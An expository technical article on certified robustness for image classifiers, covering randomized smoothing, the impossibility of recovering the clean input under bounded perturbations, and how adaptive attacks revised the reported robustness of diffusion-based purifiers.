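# Certified robustness and the unknown clean input: what a defender can know about an adversarially perturbed input

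## The clean input, the received input and the certificate

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it the wrong class. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reprints the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels a gibbon after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. It also shows a stop sign partly covered by stickers. A person still recognises the sign at once, but visible changes like this have also fooled image classifiers.

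Researchers have proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have broken most of them. Certified defences were developed in response, and they come with a mathematical proof that the classifier's output stays the same when its input changes within a stated limit. Each proof applies to a particular input, but a defender in practice has only the input that arrived, which may be the original or an altered copy. Work on certified defences normally assumes that the defender cannot recover the original. How much the defender can still infer about it, and how useful the proof then is, depends on the kind of alteration the adversary is allowed to make.

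### The order of play

The clean input x is the input before any adversary modifies it, and the received input x' is the one that reaches the classifier. The two may be identical. The simplest adversary, and the one most of the theory concerns, adds a perturbation δ whose size is at most a budget ε, so that x' = x + δ.

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of ε means that no single pixel changes by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels, so the adversary can make a large change to one pixel or small changes to many. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows the adversary to take one pixel from black to white (255 steps on the usual scale) or to shift a thousand pixels by about 8 steps each.

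The defender first trains the classifier and freezes it, along with any processing around it. The adversary then studies the defence, looks at x and chooses δ. Finally, the defender receives only x' and must answer.

The adversary is usually assumed to know a great deal at the second step. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) grants the attacker full white-box access, including the parameters of the classifier and any auxiliary model, and knowledge of what the defence does at test time. Only the state of the random number generator stays hidden. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly give the adversary the clean input as well. The adversary therefore knows x, x' and the classifier, but the defender does not know x.

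The usual assumption about the defender has two parts. The first is that the defender has no access to the clean input x. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) state in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that, for rotated images, the defender has the transformed image at inference time but neither the original nor the angle. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the clean point "latent", which means the same thing.

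The defender also has no label showing whether anybody attacked x'. The literature is less explicit about this assumption, which readers have to infer from parenthetical remarks. Fischer and colleagues compute a certificate for the "(possibly perturbed) input", and Zargarbashi and colleagues apply theirs to each "(potentially perturbed)" one, adding that most inputs a system receives are probably clean. Neither method uses such a label. If a reliable one existed, the defender could discard the attacked inputs and classify the rest without a certificate.

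The defender doesn't know the particular clean input x, but may well know a lot about clean inputs in general, at least from the training data. Zargarbashi and colleagues, for example, use a few hundred unlabelled clean examples to tune a substitute that takes less computation than a certificate. A defender who trusts the perturbation budget ε also knows that x lies within ε of the received input x'.

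All of this belongs to the threat model, the statement of what the adversary can do and know. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence and ask that it specify the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because a defence without one is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. Attacks must be judged against the same threat model. If a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size 1.5, an attack that succeeds with a small ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm above 1.5 may be useful research, but it does not break the claim. For the adversary's knowledge, they follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. The defender may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as noise drawn afresh for each query, but must assume that the method is public.

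They acknowledge that norm-bounded adversaries match real threats poorly. They defend studying such adversaries on the grounds that a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, though success against small perturbations does not carry over to anything else. For the question of the clean input, the threat model must also specify what the defender sees, which their list omits. A method that uses x at run time without disclosing it addresses a different problem, however carefully the adversary is specified.

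### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same output on every input in a stated region. *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacks against graph classifiers, defines this region by the threat model, so the prediction stays the same under anything the specified adversary can do. For an additive adversary, the region is a ball. A certificate for the classifier f at the point x with radius r proves that f(z) = f(x) for every z within distance r of x. The certified radius at x is the radius of the ball on which a method has proved the output constant.

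Most methods are sound but incomplete. A certificate guarantees that the output is constant on the ball, but the classifier may also be stable there when the method issues no certificate.

The definition of a certificate does not mention the true class, so a proof that the panda photograph and all its near neighbours are classified as "gibbon" is a valid certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified a ResNet-50, a common image network, on photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, they obtained certificates for 70.06% of the images, but only 56.08% of the images had both a certificate and the right class. About one in five certificates was therefore for a wrong answer.

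The definition also does not require the point at the centre to be clean. It applies to both x and x', and what a certificate means in use depends on which of them is at the centre.

Several methods can produce the proof. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, outer bounds on the values that any input in the ball could produce, and it certifies the input if the final bounds leave only one class possible. Lipschitz methods bound how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes, so a large enough lead for the top class cannot vanish within the ball. Some networks built on this principle also decline to answer when the lead is too small. Randomized smoothing, the method that scales best to large networks, works differently.

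### Randomized smoothing

Other researchers had already proposed smoothing and proved guarantees for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the largest radius that smoothing with Gaussian noise can guarantee. The method works with any base classifier f. Random noise is added to an input x, drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. f then classifies the noisy input, and this is repeated many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often.

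Suppose that f gives the winning class with probability p_A over the noise, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g returns the same class on every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero at p = 0.5, negative for smaller p, and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

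Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 80% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon", the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.12, or about 0.53. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.53 can change g's answer.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. All that the prover knows about f is that it returns "panda" on at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. If the adversary moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Cohen and colleagues ask which f, among all those that fit the known share, would lose the most votes in the move. The answer is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. Even for that classifier, the share of votes for "panda" after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). With the numbers above and a move of 0.3, this is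 Φ(0.84 − 0.60), about 60%, and "panda" still wins. The share drops to one half when ‖δ‖ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A), about 0.42. (The radius is smaller than 0.53 because, with two classes, all of the remaining 20% goes to a single rival.)

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula cannot be improved without further knowledge of f. For any perturbation larger than R, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer changes. R is the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone, and the actual network may be stable well beyond it.

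For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly. The defender estimates them by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound on p_A and an upper one on p_B in the formula. The certificate then holds with a high probability that the defender chooses, but each input takes about 2,000 runs of the network. Sampling also caps the radius. If all 2,000 copies get the same label, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.9966, which at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.35.

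More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote shares, but it also makes the base classifier's task harder. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of labelled clean test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a radius of at least ε. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each ℓ2 budget and reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a budget of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The larger budgets needed more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

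### Offline scores and run-time certificates

All of those percentages come from photographs that no adversary had altered and whose correct class the experimenters knew. A defender has neither x nor any label, so it may be unclear how the percentages apply to the inputs they receive. Fischer and colleagues address this by distinguishing two guarantees. A distributional guarantee is a score computed offline on a test set, and it holds in expectation for inputs drawn from the same distribution. An individual guarantee is a certificate computed online for each input as it arrives.

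The distributional guarantee can use x and the true label because the person computing it is evaluating the defence and has access to both. For example, the certification procedure in *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence against adversaries who paste a patch onto an image, takes a clean image, its true label and the threat model. The paper confines certification to labelled images because checking correctness requires the label. If the evaluator finds that g classifies x correctly and that its output is constant for all perturbations within the budget, then g will also be correct on any x' that the adversary could have made from x. A defender who later receives such an x' can run g on it without x, the label or the certificate, just as a classifier can be used without the labels that were needed to measure its test accuracy.

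Some papers blur this distinction. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that smoothing "inherently depends on the clean input x" because certification aims at a guarantee for that specific input. This is a fair description of the evaluator's calculation, but not of the classifier of Cohen and colleagues, which anyone can run on any input with the same σ. If a method sets the noise based on x, the classifier also depends on the clean input, which is a problem for a defender who has only the perturbed one.

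For an individual guarantee, the defender computes the certified radius around the received input x' and compares it with ε. Zargarbashi and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to use the prediction if the certificate holds and abstain otherwise. If the adversary is additive and the radius is large enough, the ball around x' contains the clean input x, so the classifier would have given x the same class. The defender cannot check whether that class is correct.

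One of the two guarantees can hold for an input while the other fails. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the clean panda's certified radius is 0.53. Every permitted attack fails, and the evaluator counts the image as a success. But an adversary who moves the image by 0.3 towards the boundary may leave the defender with an x' whose certified radius is only 0.23. The classifier still answers "panda", but the defender can't certify that answer because 0.23 is less than the budget.

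For additive perturbations, the same theorem serves both purposes because distance is symmetric and the evaluator's ball has the same shape as the defender's. Rotations are harder to handle because rotating an image and then rotating it back does not restore the original pixels. Fischer and colleagues list several earlier certification methods for rotated images that offer a distributional guarantee but not an individual one.

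## Bounded additive noise: why the clean input cannot be recovered

When an adversary adds bounded noise, the defender knows for certain only that the clean input x lies within distance ε of the received input x'. That is enough to make a run-time certificate useful, but far too little to find x except in special cases.

The possible originals are all the clean inputs that the adversary could have turned into x'. If any point of the input space can be a clean input, they fill the whole ball of radius ε around x'. If only some points can be clean inputs, such as natural photographs, the possible originals are those that lie inside the ball.

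### Why the certificate does not need x

Fischer and colleagues give the argument in their introduction. Suppose the adversary perturbs the clean input x and sends x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the defender proves that the classifier f gives the same output on every point within ε of x'. The distance from x' to x is ‖−δ‖ = ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the proof covers x, and f(x) = f(x'). The defender doesn't need to know which of the covered points is x. The argument holds in every norm, but not for rotated images.

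If every point in the ball could be the original, the defender also needs a proof that f(z) = f(x') for every z in the ball. If f(z) ≠ f(x') for some z, that z could be the original, so the defender does not know what f would have output on the clean input. If only some points in the ball could be the original, a proof for those points is enough.

A certified answer may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the input may already have been attacked. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, the formula of Cohen and colleagues would give this classifier a certified radius of 0.34 at every point.

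Working around x' instead of x doubles the radius the clean input needs to guarantee a constant output, from ε to 2ε. By the triangle inequality, the ball of radius ε around x' lies inside the ball of radius 2ε around x, so if the output is constant on the larger ball, it is also constant within ε of any x' the adversary can send (this step is a reconstruction, not a published result). A clean input whose radius is between ε and 2ε, like the panda with a radius of 0.53 against a budget of 0.5, does not have this guarantee.

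The same holds for the radius that randomized smoothing computes, because moving the input shrinks the radius by at most the length of the move. Against a budget of 0.5, a defender using the ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues could expect correct answers on at least 49% of images whatever the adversary does. For the defender to be sure of also having a large enough certificate at run time, the figure drops to 37%, which is their result for a radius of 1.0. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different noise levels and sampling error slightly lowers both.

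### Two clean inputs with the same received input

Nobody seems to have published a proof that the clean input is unrecoverable under additive noise, perhaps because the proof is only three lines long. The version here is reconstructed from the definitions.

Let a and b be two distinct clean inputs at most 2ε apart, and let m = (a + b)/2 be their midpoint. Both a and b are within ε of m, so an adversary who starts from either one may send m. Let ρ be any function that maps a received input to an estimate of the clean one. Since ρ(m) is a single point, it cannot equal both a and b, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

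The proof makes no assumption about how ρ works. Even a neural network trained on every photograph ever taken would have to give one output for one input. Making ρ random does not help. If it returns a with probability p, it returns b with probability at most 1 − p, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of the two. Storing pixels as whole numbers, as real images do, does not help either, at least under the ℓ∞ norm. If a and b differ by at most 16 steps in every pixel, some whole-number image is within 8 steps of both.

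The argument relies on the adversary's freedom to choose m. If the defender knew that the adversary always ran one particular program, and that this program never mapped two clean inputs to the same x', the defender could in principle invert it. But the threat model allows every δ within the budget, and an adversary who has studied the defence will look for inputs on which ρ fails. ρ may still do well on most received inputs, which is what researchers who train purifiers hope for.

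Two clean inputs can be this close when, for example, a fixed camera takes two frames of the same scene and sensor noise makes them slightly different. If the noise changes each pixel by at most 3 steps, the frames differ by at most 6 steps at any pixel. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps can then turn one frame directly into the other, without using the midpoint.

In that case, hardly anybody cares which frame was the original. A defender may be content with an estimate close to x, so it matters how close an estimate can get.

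### How far off the estimate must be

Suppose every point in the ball of radius ε around x' is a possible original, and the defender's estimate z lies at distance t from x'. Moving a distance ε from x' directly away from z leads to a possible original at distance ε + t from z. Returning x' unchanged therefore gives the smallest worst-case error, ε, and any correction increases that error by the correction's length. This bound is also a reconstruction, and it holds in any norm.

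The bound gets weaker when some points of the ball cannot be clean inputs. For example, pixel values cannot be negative, so if the ℓ∞ budget is 8 steps and a received pixel is 0, its original value was between 0 and 8, and a guess of 4 is off by at most 4. This helps the defender little, because the ℓ∞ error of an image is the largest error in any of its pixels, and a guess for a pixel in the middle of the scale can still be off by 8. In general, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the possible clean inputs, and its worst-case error is the radius of that ball.

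An example with two-pixel images, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, can be checked by hand. Let a = (0.20, 0.10) and b = (0.32, 0.26) be clean images, and let the adversary have an ℓ2 budget of 0.10. The images differ by 0.12 in the first pixel and 0.16 in the second, so they are 0.20 apart, twice the budget. The defender receives their midpoint, m = (0.26, 0.18).

| Estimate the defender returns | Error if the original was a | Error if the original was b | Worst error over the whole ball |
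|---|---|---|---|
| m itself, (0.26, 0.18) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| halfway from m to a, (0.23, 0.14) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| a, (0.20, 0.10) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The defender now has a classifier that uses only the first pixel and outputs "dark" below 0.40 and "light" above it. The received image m is classified as "dark" and is 0.14 from the boundary, which is more than the budget, so every possible original, including a and b, is also classified as "dark". The defender can therefore certify this label without knowing which image the adversary started from.

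If the boundary is at 0.30 instead, the classifier still labels m "dark", but m is only 0.04 from the boundary. The certificate at a radius of 0.10 must fail because the classifier labels a "dark" and b "light". The defender's ignorance of x now matters, and no amount of computation on m will remove it.

### What happens if the defender is assumed to know x

Suppose we assume the difficulty away by giving the defender a function ρ such that ρ(x') = x for every clean input x and every permitted perturbation. The defended classifier would compute f(ρ(x')) = f(x), so its accuracy under attack would equal its accuracy without an attack, whatever the perturbation budget.

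Measurements by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, show how much this would distort a result. They trained an ordinary network with no defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 93.81% of clean test images correctly and 0.00% of images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 steps per pixel. With a perfect ρ in front of it, the same network would score 93.81% at every budget. Any other network would also keep its clean accuracy, because all of the robustness would come from the assumed ρ. A certificate for the combined system would therefore carry no information about f.

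At large budgets the assumption also contradicts the threat model. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey one, and ρ would then have to recover every original from that single input. A classifier can give the grey image only one class, so with ten equally common classes, no defence that sees only the perturbed image can guarantee more than 10% accuracy. If measured accuracy is 93.81% at this budget, either the defender got information about x some other way or the attack was too weak.

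No published paper appears to call a setting with a known clean input trivial or meaningless, so this argument is again a reconstruction. The closest published criticisms are about other problems. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) object that earlier methods that vary the noise by input lack formal guarantees. Cullen and colleagues object to an assumption about the label. They point out that the common description of a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example is correct only in the setting of many academic papers, which presume "oracle level knowledge of the true class".

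A defender could also be given some function of x but not x itself. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* comes close to this. Its method shifts each pixel by an offset μ(x) and adds noise with spread σ(x). It computes μ(x) and σ(x) from the clean input alone and keeps them fixed for every perturbed version of that input. The paper's theorem holds for any functions μ and σ of x.

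Such a theorem allows extreme choices of μ. For example, suppose the defender stores, for each class c, one picture t_c that f classifies very stably, and sets μ(x) = t_c − x, where c is the class f gives to x. When the adversary sends x + δ, the base classifier receives t_c + δ plus noise. The conditions of the theorem hold, but the certified radius is that of the stored picture and does not depend on the behaviour of f near x. The method in the paper does not do this; its offsets come from a small trained network with capped outputs. Still, a fixed function of x can be as useful to a defender as x itself, so a threat model that gives the defender the value of such a function must list that value as part of what the defender knows.

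### Clean inputs that lie far apart

The midpoint argument requires two clean inputs within 2ε of each other. If there are no such pairs, the defender can recover the clean input. Suppose the clean input is x and the defender receives x', which is within ε of x. Any other clean input is more than 2ε from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than ε from x'. The defender can therefore recover x by looking up the clean input nearest to x'.

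Error-correcting codes use the same fact. The simplest code sends each bit three times, so the codewords for 0 and 1 are 000 and 111, which differ in three places. A receiver who gets 010 decodes it as 000, which is correct if the channel flipped at most one bit. If the sender only doubles each bit, the codewords are 00 and 11, and a single flip can produce 01, which is equally far from both, like the earlier midpoint. A code can correct t errors with certainty if every two codewords differ in more than 2t places. Coding theorists call this unique decoding.

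Error-correcting codes work because an engineer spaces the codewords apart and gives the receiver the full list. Photographs have no designed spacing, and the defender has at most a sample of them. The clean input is normally a photograph outside that sample, so looking up the nearest known image returns a different picture. Recovery is even harder when clean inputs vary continuously, because some of them are then arbitrarily close together, as with the possible frames of a room filmed while the light fades. Exact recovery is therefore realistic only for a short, known list of isolated inputs, such as a fixed set of symbols that a machine always renders in the same way.

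### Recovering the label instead

A classifier only has to return the class of x, not x itself. If the adversary sends the midpoint between two panda photographs, the defender cannot tell which one it came from, but "panda" is correct for both. The label is recoverable in principle whenever inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, even if inputs of the same class are closer than that, because no perturbed input could then have come from two different classes.

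*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) illustrates this with a dataset of two points from different classes. A classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the points withstands perturbations of up to half the distance between them. By the midpoint argument, no classifier can do better on both points.

Yang and colleagues prove the general version. They call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier measures the distance from the received input to the nearest possible clean input of each class and picks the closest class. A clean panda is at distance 0 from the panda class and at least 2r from every other class. If the adversary moves it by up to r, it is at most r from the panda class and at least r from every other, so "panda" remains the closest class. The separation must be slightly more than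 2r to rule out a tie at the midpoint. The classifier is accurate and robust without estimating x.

They then checked whether real images are separated in this way. For each of four datasets, they found the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels, and between a test image and a training image with a different label. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

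| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In these samples, any two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images of different classes differ by 54 steps in at least one pixel, and the usual adversary may change each pixel by at most 8. The adversary therefore cannot turn a cat and a dog from these samples into the same image.

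Yang and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.094 for SVHN after removing three of its 73,257 examples. Two were copies of the same image with different labels, and the third was very noisy. They also cleaned Restricted ImageNet, which had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. An image with two labels has a separation of zero, and no classifier can get both labels right, even without an adversary.

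The measurements are good evidence about labels but no evidence that anyone could recover x, because they cover only pairs with different labels. Two photographs of dogs might be well within 2ε of each other. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it, and Yang and colleagues accept that the underlying classes might come close together or touch. They argue that such near-collisions must be rare, because otherwise some would have turned up in the test sets.

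The result also depends on the budget and the norm. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, SVHN has two differently labelled training images whose midpoint the adversary can reach from either one, and every classifier is wrong about one of them at that midpoint. For ℓ2 budgets, the table gives only a weak guarantee. The ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than the ℓ∞ distance, so differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ2. But a common ℓ2 budget for that dataset is 36/255, or about 0.141, and twice that is 0.282, which is more than the guaranteed distance. The true ℓ2 distances are very probably much larger, since different photographs differ in nearly every pixel, but these measurements don't establish it.

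### Why separation has not been enough

Even if a perfect classifier exists for these datasets, the training methods that Yang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 did not come close to it. The best classified 52.32% of test images correctly under attack at the budget of 0.031. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, reached about 93% under attack on the training images but only 43.51% on the test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is the poor generalisation of current training methods, not the data.

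A less hopeful explanation, from Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), is that learning the robust classifier may take far more data than anyone has. In their example problem, each input has d coordinates. All but the last are +1 or −1 at random. The last is either +δ or −δ for some small δ, and its sign is the label. A fixed rule φ determines this sign from the other coordinates, and φ can be any rule.

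An ordinary learner reads the label off the last coordinate and is always right on clean inputs. An adversary with a budget of δ can set that coordinate to zero. The learner then has to get the label from φ, which it can learn only for combinations of the other coordinates that appeared in training. With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 17 coordinates. The 16 large ones have 65,536 possible combinations, of which the training set covers at most 1.5%. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy under attack, averaged over all rules φ, is below 51%, while someone who knew φ would score 100%.

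The same construction shows that exact recovery can be possible in principle but not in practice, though Prach and Lampert do not discuss it in those terms. Any two clean inputs differ by 2 in at least one large coordinate, so for every budget ε below 1 they are more than 2ε apart, and a defender who knew the set of possible clean inputs could recover the right one exactly. Without knowing φ, the defender can still restore the large coordinates by rounding them to +1 or −1, but cannot determine the last coordinate.

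Prach and Lampert also prove a limit in the other direction. If a classifier exists that withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ, then different classes must be at least 2δ apart, by essentially the midpoint argument applied to labels. With enough training data, copying the label of the nearest training image then gives at least 99% accuracy, on average, against perturbations of size δ/2. Their theorem requires 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples, where d is the number of pixels and ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and δ = 0.1, that is 37 × 10^784 images.

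That number is sufficient but not necessary, and real images have far more structure than the theorem's worst case. Prach and Lampert trained robust networks on larger and larger portions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes), and robust accuracy rose reliably with the amount of data.

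## Purifiers that estimate the clean input

A purifier is a function that maps the received input x' to an estimate of the clean input, which an ordinary classifier then labels. The estimate cannot always be exact, because two clean inputs can lead to the same x', but it might be good enough on most inputs. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that once a model is in use the defender controls only the input samples, and they list purification among the defences available then. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged, so a defender can add it to a network somebody else trained.

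Researchers have built purifiers from several kinds of generative models, which learn to produce images like those in their training sets. Recent purifiers mostly use diffusion models.

### How a diffusion purifier works

To train a diffusion model, a developer adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to clean images and trains a network to predict the original images. The trained network can generate new images from pure noise by removing a little of it at a time.

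A purifier starts from a partly noisy picture instead. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a purifier called DiffPure. DiffPure first shrinks x' slightly and adds noise, giving √α·x' + √(1−α)·z, where z is standard Gaussian noise and a smaller α means a noisier image. It then runs the denoising steps until no noise is left, adding a smaller amount of fresh noise at each step. The classifier labels the result.

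The added noise is meant to drown out the adversary's perturbation. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues add noise up to a tenth of the way through the full schedule before denoising. On the schedule given in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), this noise has a standard deviation of about 43 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, while the usual adversary may change a pixel by up to 8. Nie and colleagues prove that as the noise increases, the distributions of noised attacked images and noised clean images get steadily closer. Too much noise also erases what the image shows, so accuracy on clean images falls as the noise level rises.

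They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C + γ·C_s.

Here γ grows with the amount of noise, C depends mainly on the number of pixels, and C_s limits the size of the denoising network's output. The right-hand side is never smaller than ‖δ‖, the error of leaving x' unchanged. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the largest permitted ℓ∞ attack has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5, while the second term alone is about 27 on the schedule above. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that purification brings the image closer to x, although the purified images Nie and colleagues print look very much like the clean ones.

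### Attacking the purifier and the classifier together

The purifier has no information about x beyond x' and what it learned in training. If ρ is the purifier and f the classifier, the defended system computes f(ρ(x', z)), where z now stands for all the random draws. This system is itself a classifier of x'. An adversary who knows ρ and f can look for a δ that makes the whole system answer wrongly, even if the same δ would not fool f alone.

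The attacker usually searches with projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the classification loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back within the budget, and repeats. The attacker can't see the random draws, so it averages the gradient over several draws of its own. This is called expectation over transformation.

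Computing the gradient is the hard part because it has to pass back through every denoising step, and the straightforward method keeps all the intermediate results in memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients as the reasons standard attacks failed against diffusion purifiers. Many evaluators used approximate gradients instead, but a poor approximation weakens the attack and makes the defence appear stronger than it is.

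### How the reported accuracies fell

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, on 512 images per dataset. With DiffPure, the classifier labelled 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 5.44 percentage points more than the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 78.58%. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy ranged from 40.93% to 44.39% depending on the classifier. They computed the gradients for the attacks with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process. These gradients are exact only if the numerical solver has no error.

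These figures are uncertified. Each is the share of images on which a particular attack failed, so a better attack can only lower it.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* had already re-examined nine defences that adapt to each input as it arrives, and found that the original papers had overestimated the robustness of all nine. Seven were purifiers, but DiffPure was not among them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust accuracy of a purifier based on an earlier relative of diffusion models fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%. Two others fell from 65.07% to 12.6% and from 51.02% to 3.7%. Four of the defences made a robust classifier slightly worse. The nine took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the classifier alone.

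One of the errors, an almost clerical one, was in the original tests of a defence called SODEF. These tests used adversarial images that AutoAttack had generated against the undefended classifier. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and the undefended classifier was already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. On images that were actually perturbed, SODEF scored 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the classifier without it.

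In 2023, Lee and Kim tested DiffPure by replacing its denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same total noise, so that they could compute gradients directly. Under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shorter process. AutoAttack was less effective, leaving accuracy at 63.60% even with gradients from the shorter process. The accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Its original evaluation had used BPDA, which approximates the gradient of a difficult step with that of a simpler function.

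The ℓ2 result fell much less. At a budget of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy was 79.45% under PGD, about two points lower than under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 adversary is much weaker here, since changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

More exact attacks have since confirmed the ℓ∞ result. *ADBM* (2024) describes one with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step, using gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate results when needed. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) also computes exact gradients and reports 45.69% accuracy under attack for a DiffPure-type purifier. When the defender averages the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each image, accuracy on clean images rises from 89.00% to 93.33%, but accuracy under attack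 falls to 42.75%. For a purifier with a different type of diffusion model, accuracy under attack is 40.20% with one purification and 35.29% with 50.

Du and colleagues also found errors that favoured the attackers. A randomised defence sometimes misclassifies an image by chance, and an evaluator who stops at the first wrong answer counts that as a successful attack. *DiffAttack* had reported 46.88% accuracy for the DiffPure-type purifier, but when Du and colleagues re-ran its method and checked each image with 50 purifications, the accuracy was 61.57%.

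Researchers still dispute how much of the remaining accuracy comes from purification and how much from randomness. Nie and colleagues had tested a version of DiffPure that removes the noise deterministically, and its accuracy was 39.86% under the attack that left the random version at 70.64%. They concluded that randomness strengthens the defence, but it may equally have weakened their attack, since the random version's accuracy later fell to about 46%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an accuracy of 16.8% from a deterministic white-box evaluation, in which the randomness was controlled. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because under the usual threat model the adversary cannot see the random draws.

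The robustness of diffusion purifiers is also hard to measure because attacking them takes so much compute. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on a diffusion purifier did no better than random noise. A second attack, on a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. It processed 16 images a day on each A100 GPU, so two GPUs running for two days covered about 64 images.

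Papers from 2026 still evaluate new purifiers by their accuracy under attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% under ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and its tests include BPDA, the approximation that overstated GDMP's robustness. *NADD* (2026) criticises earlier work for masked and inexact gradients and measures its own accuracy under attack on 512 images.

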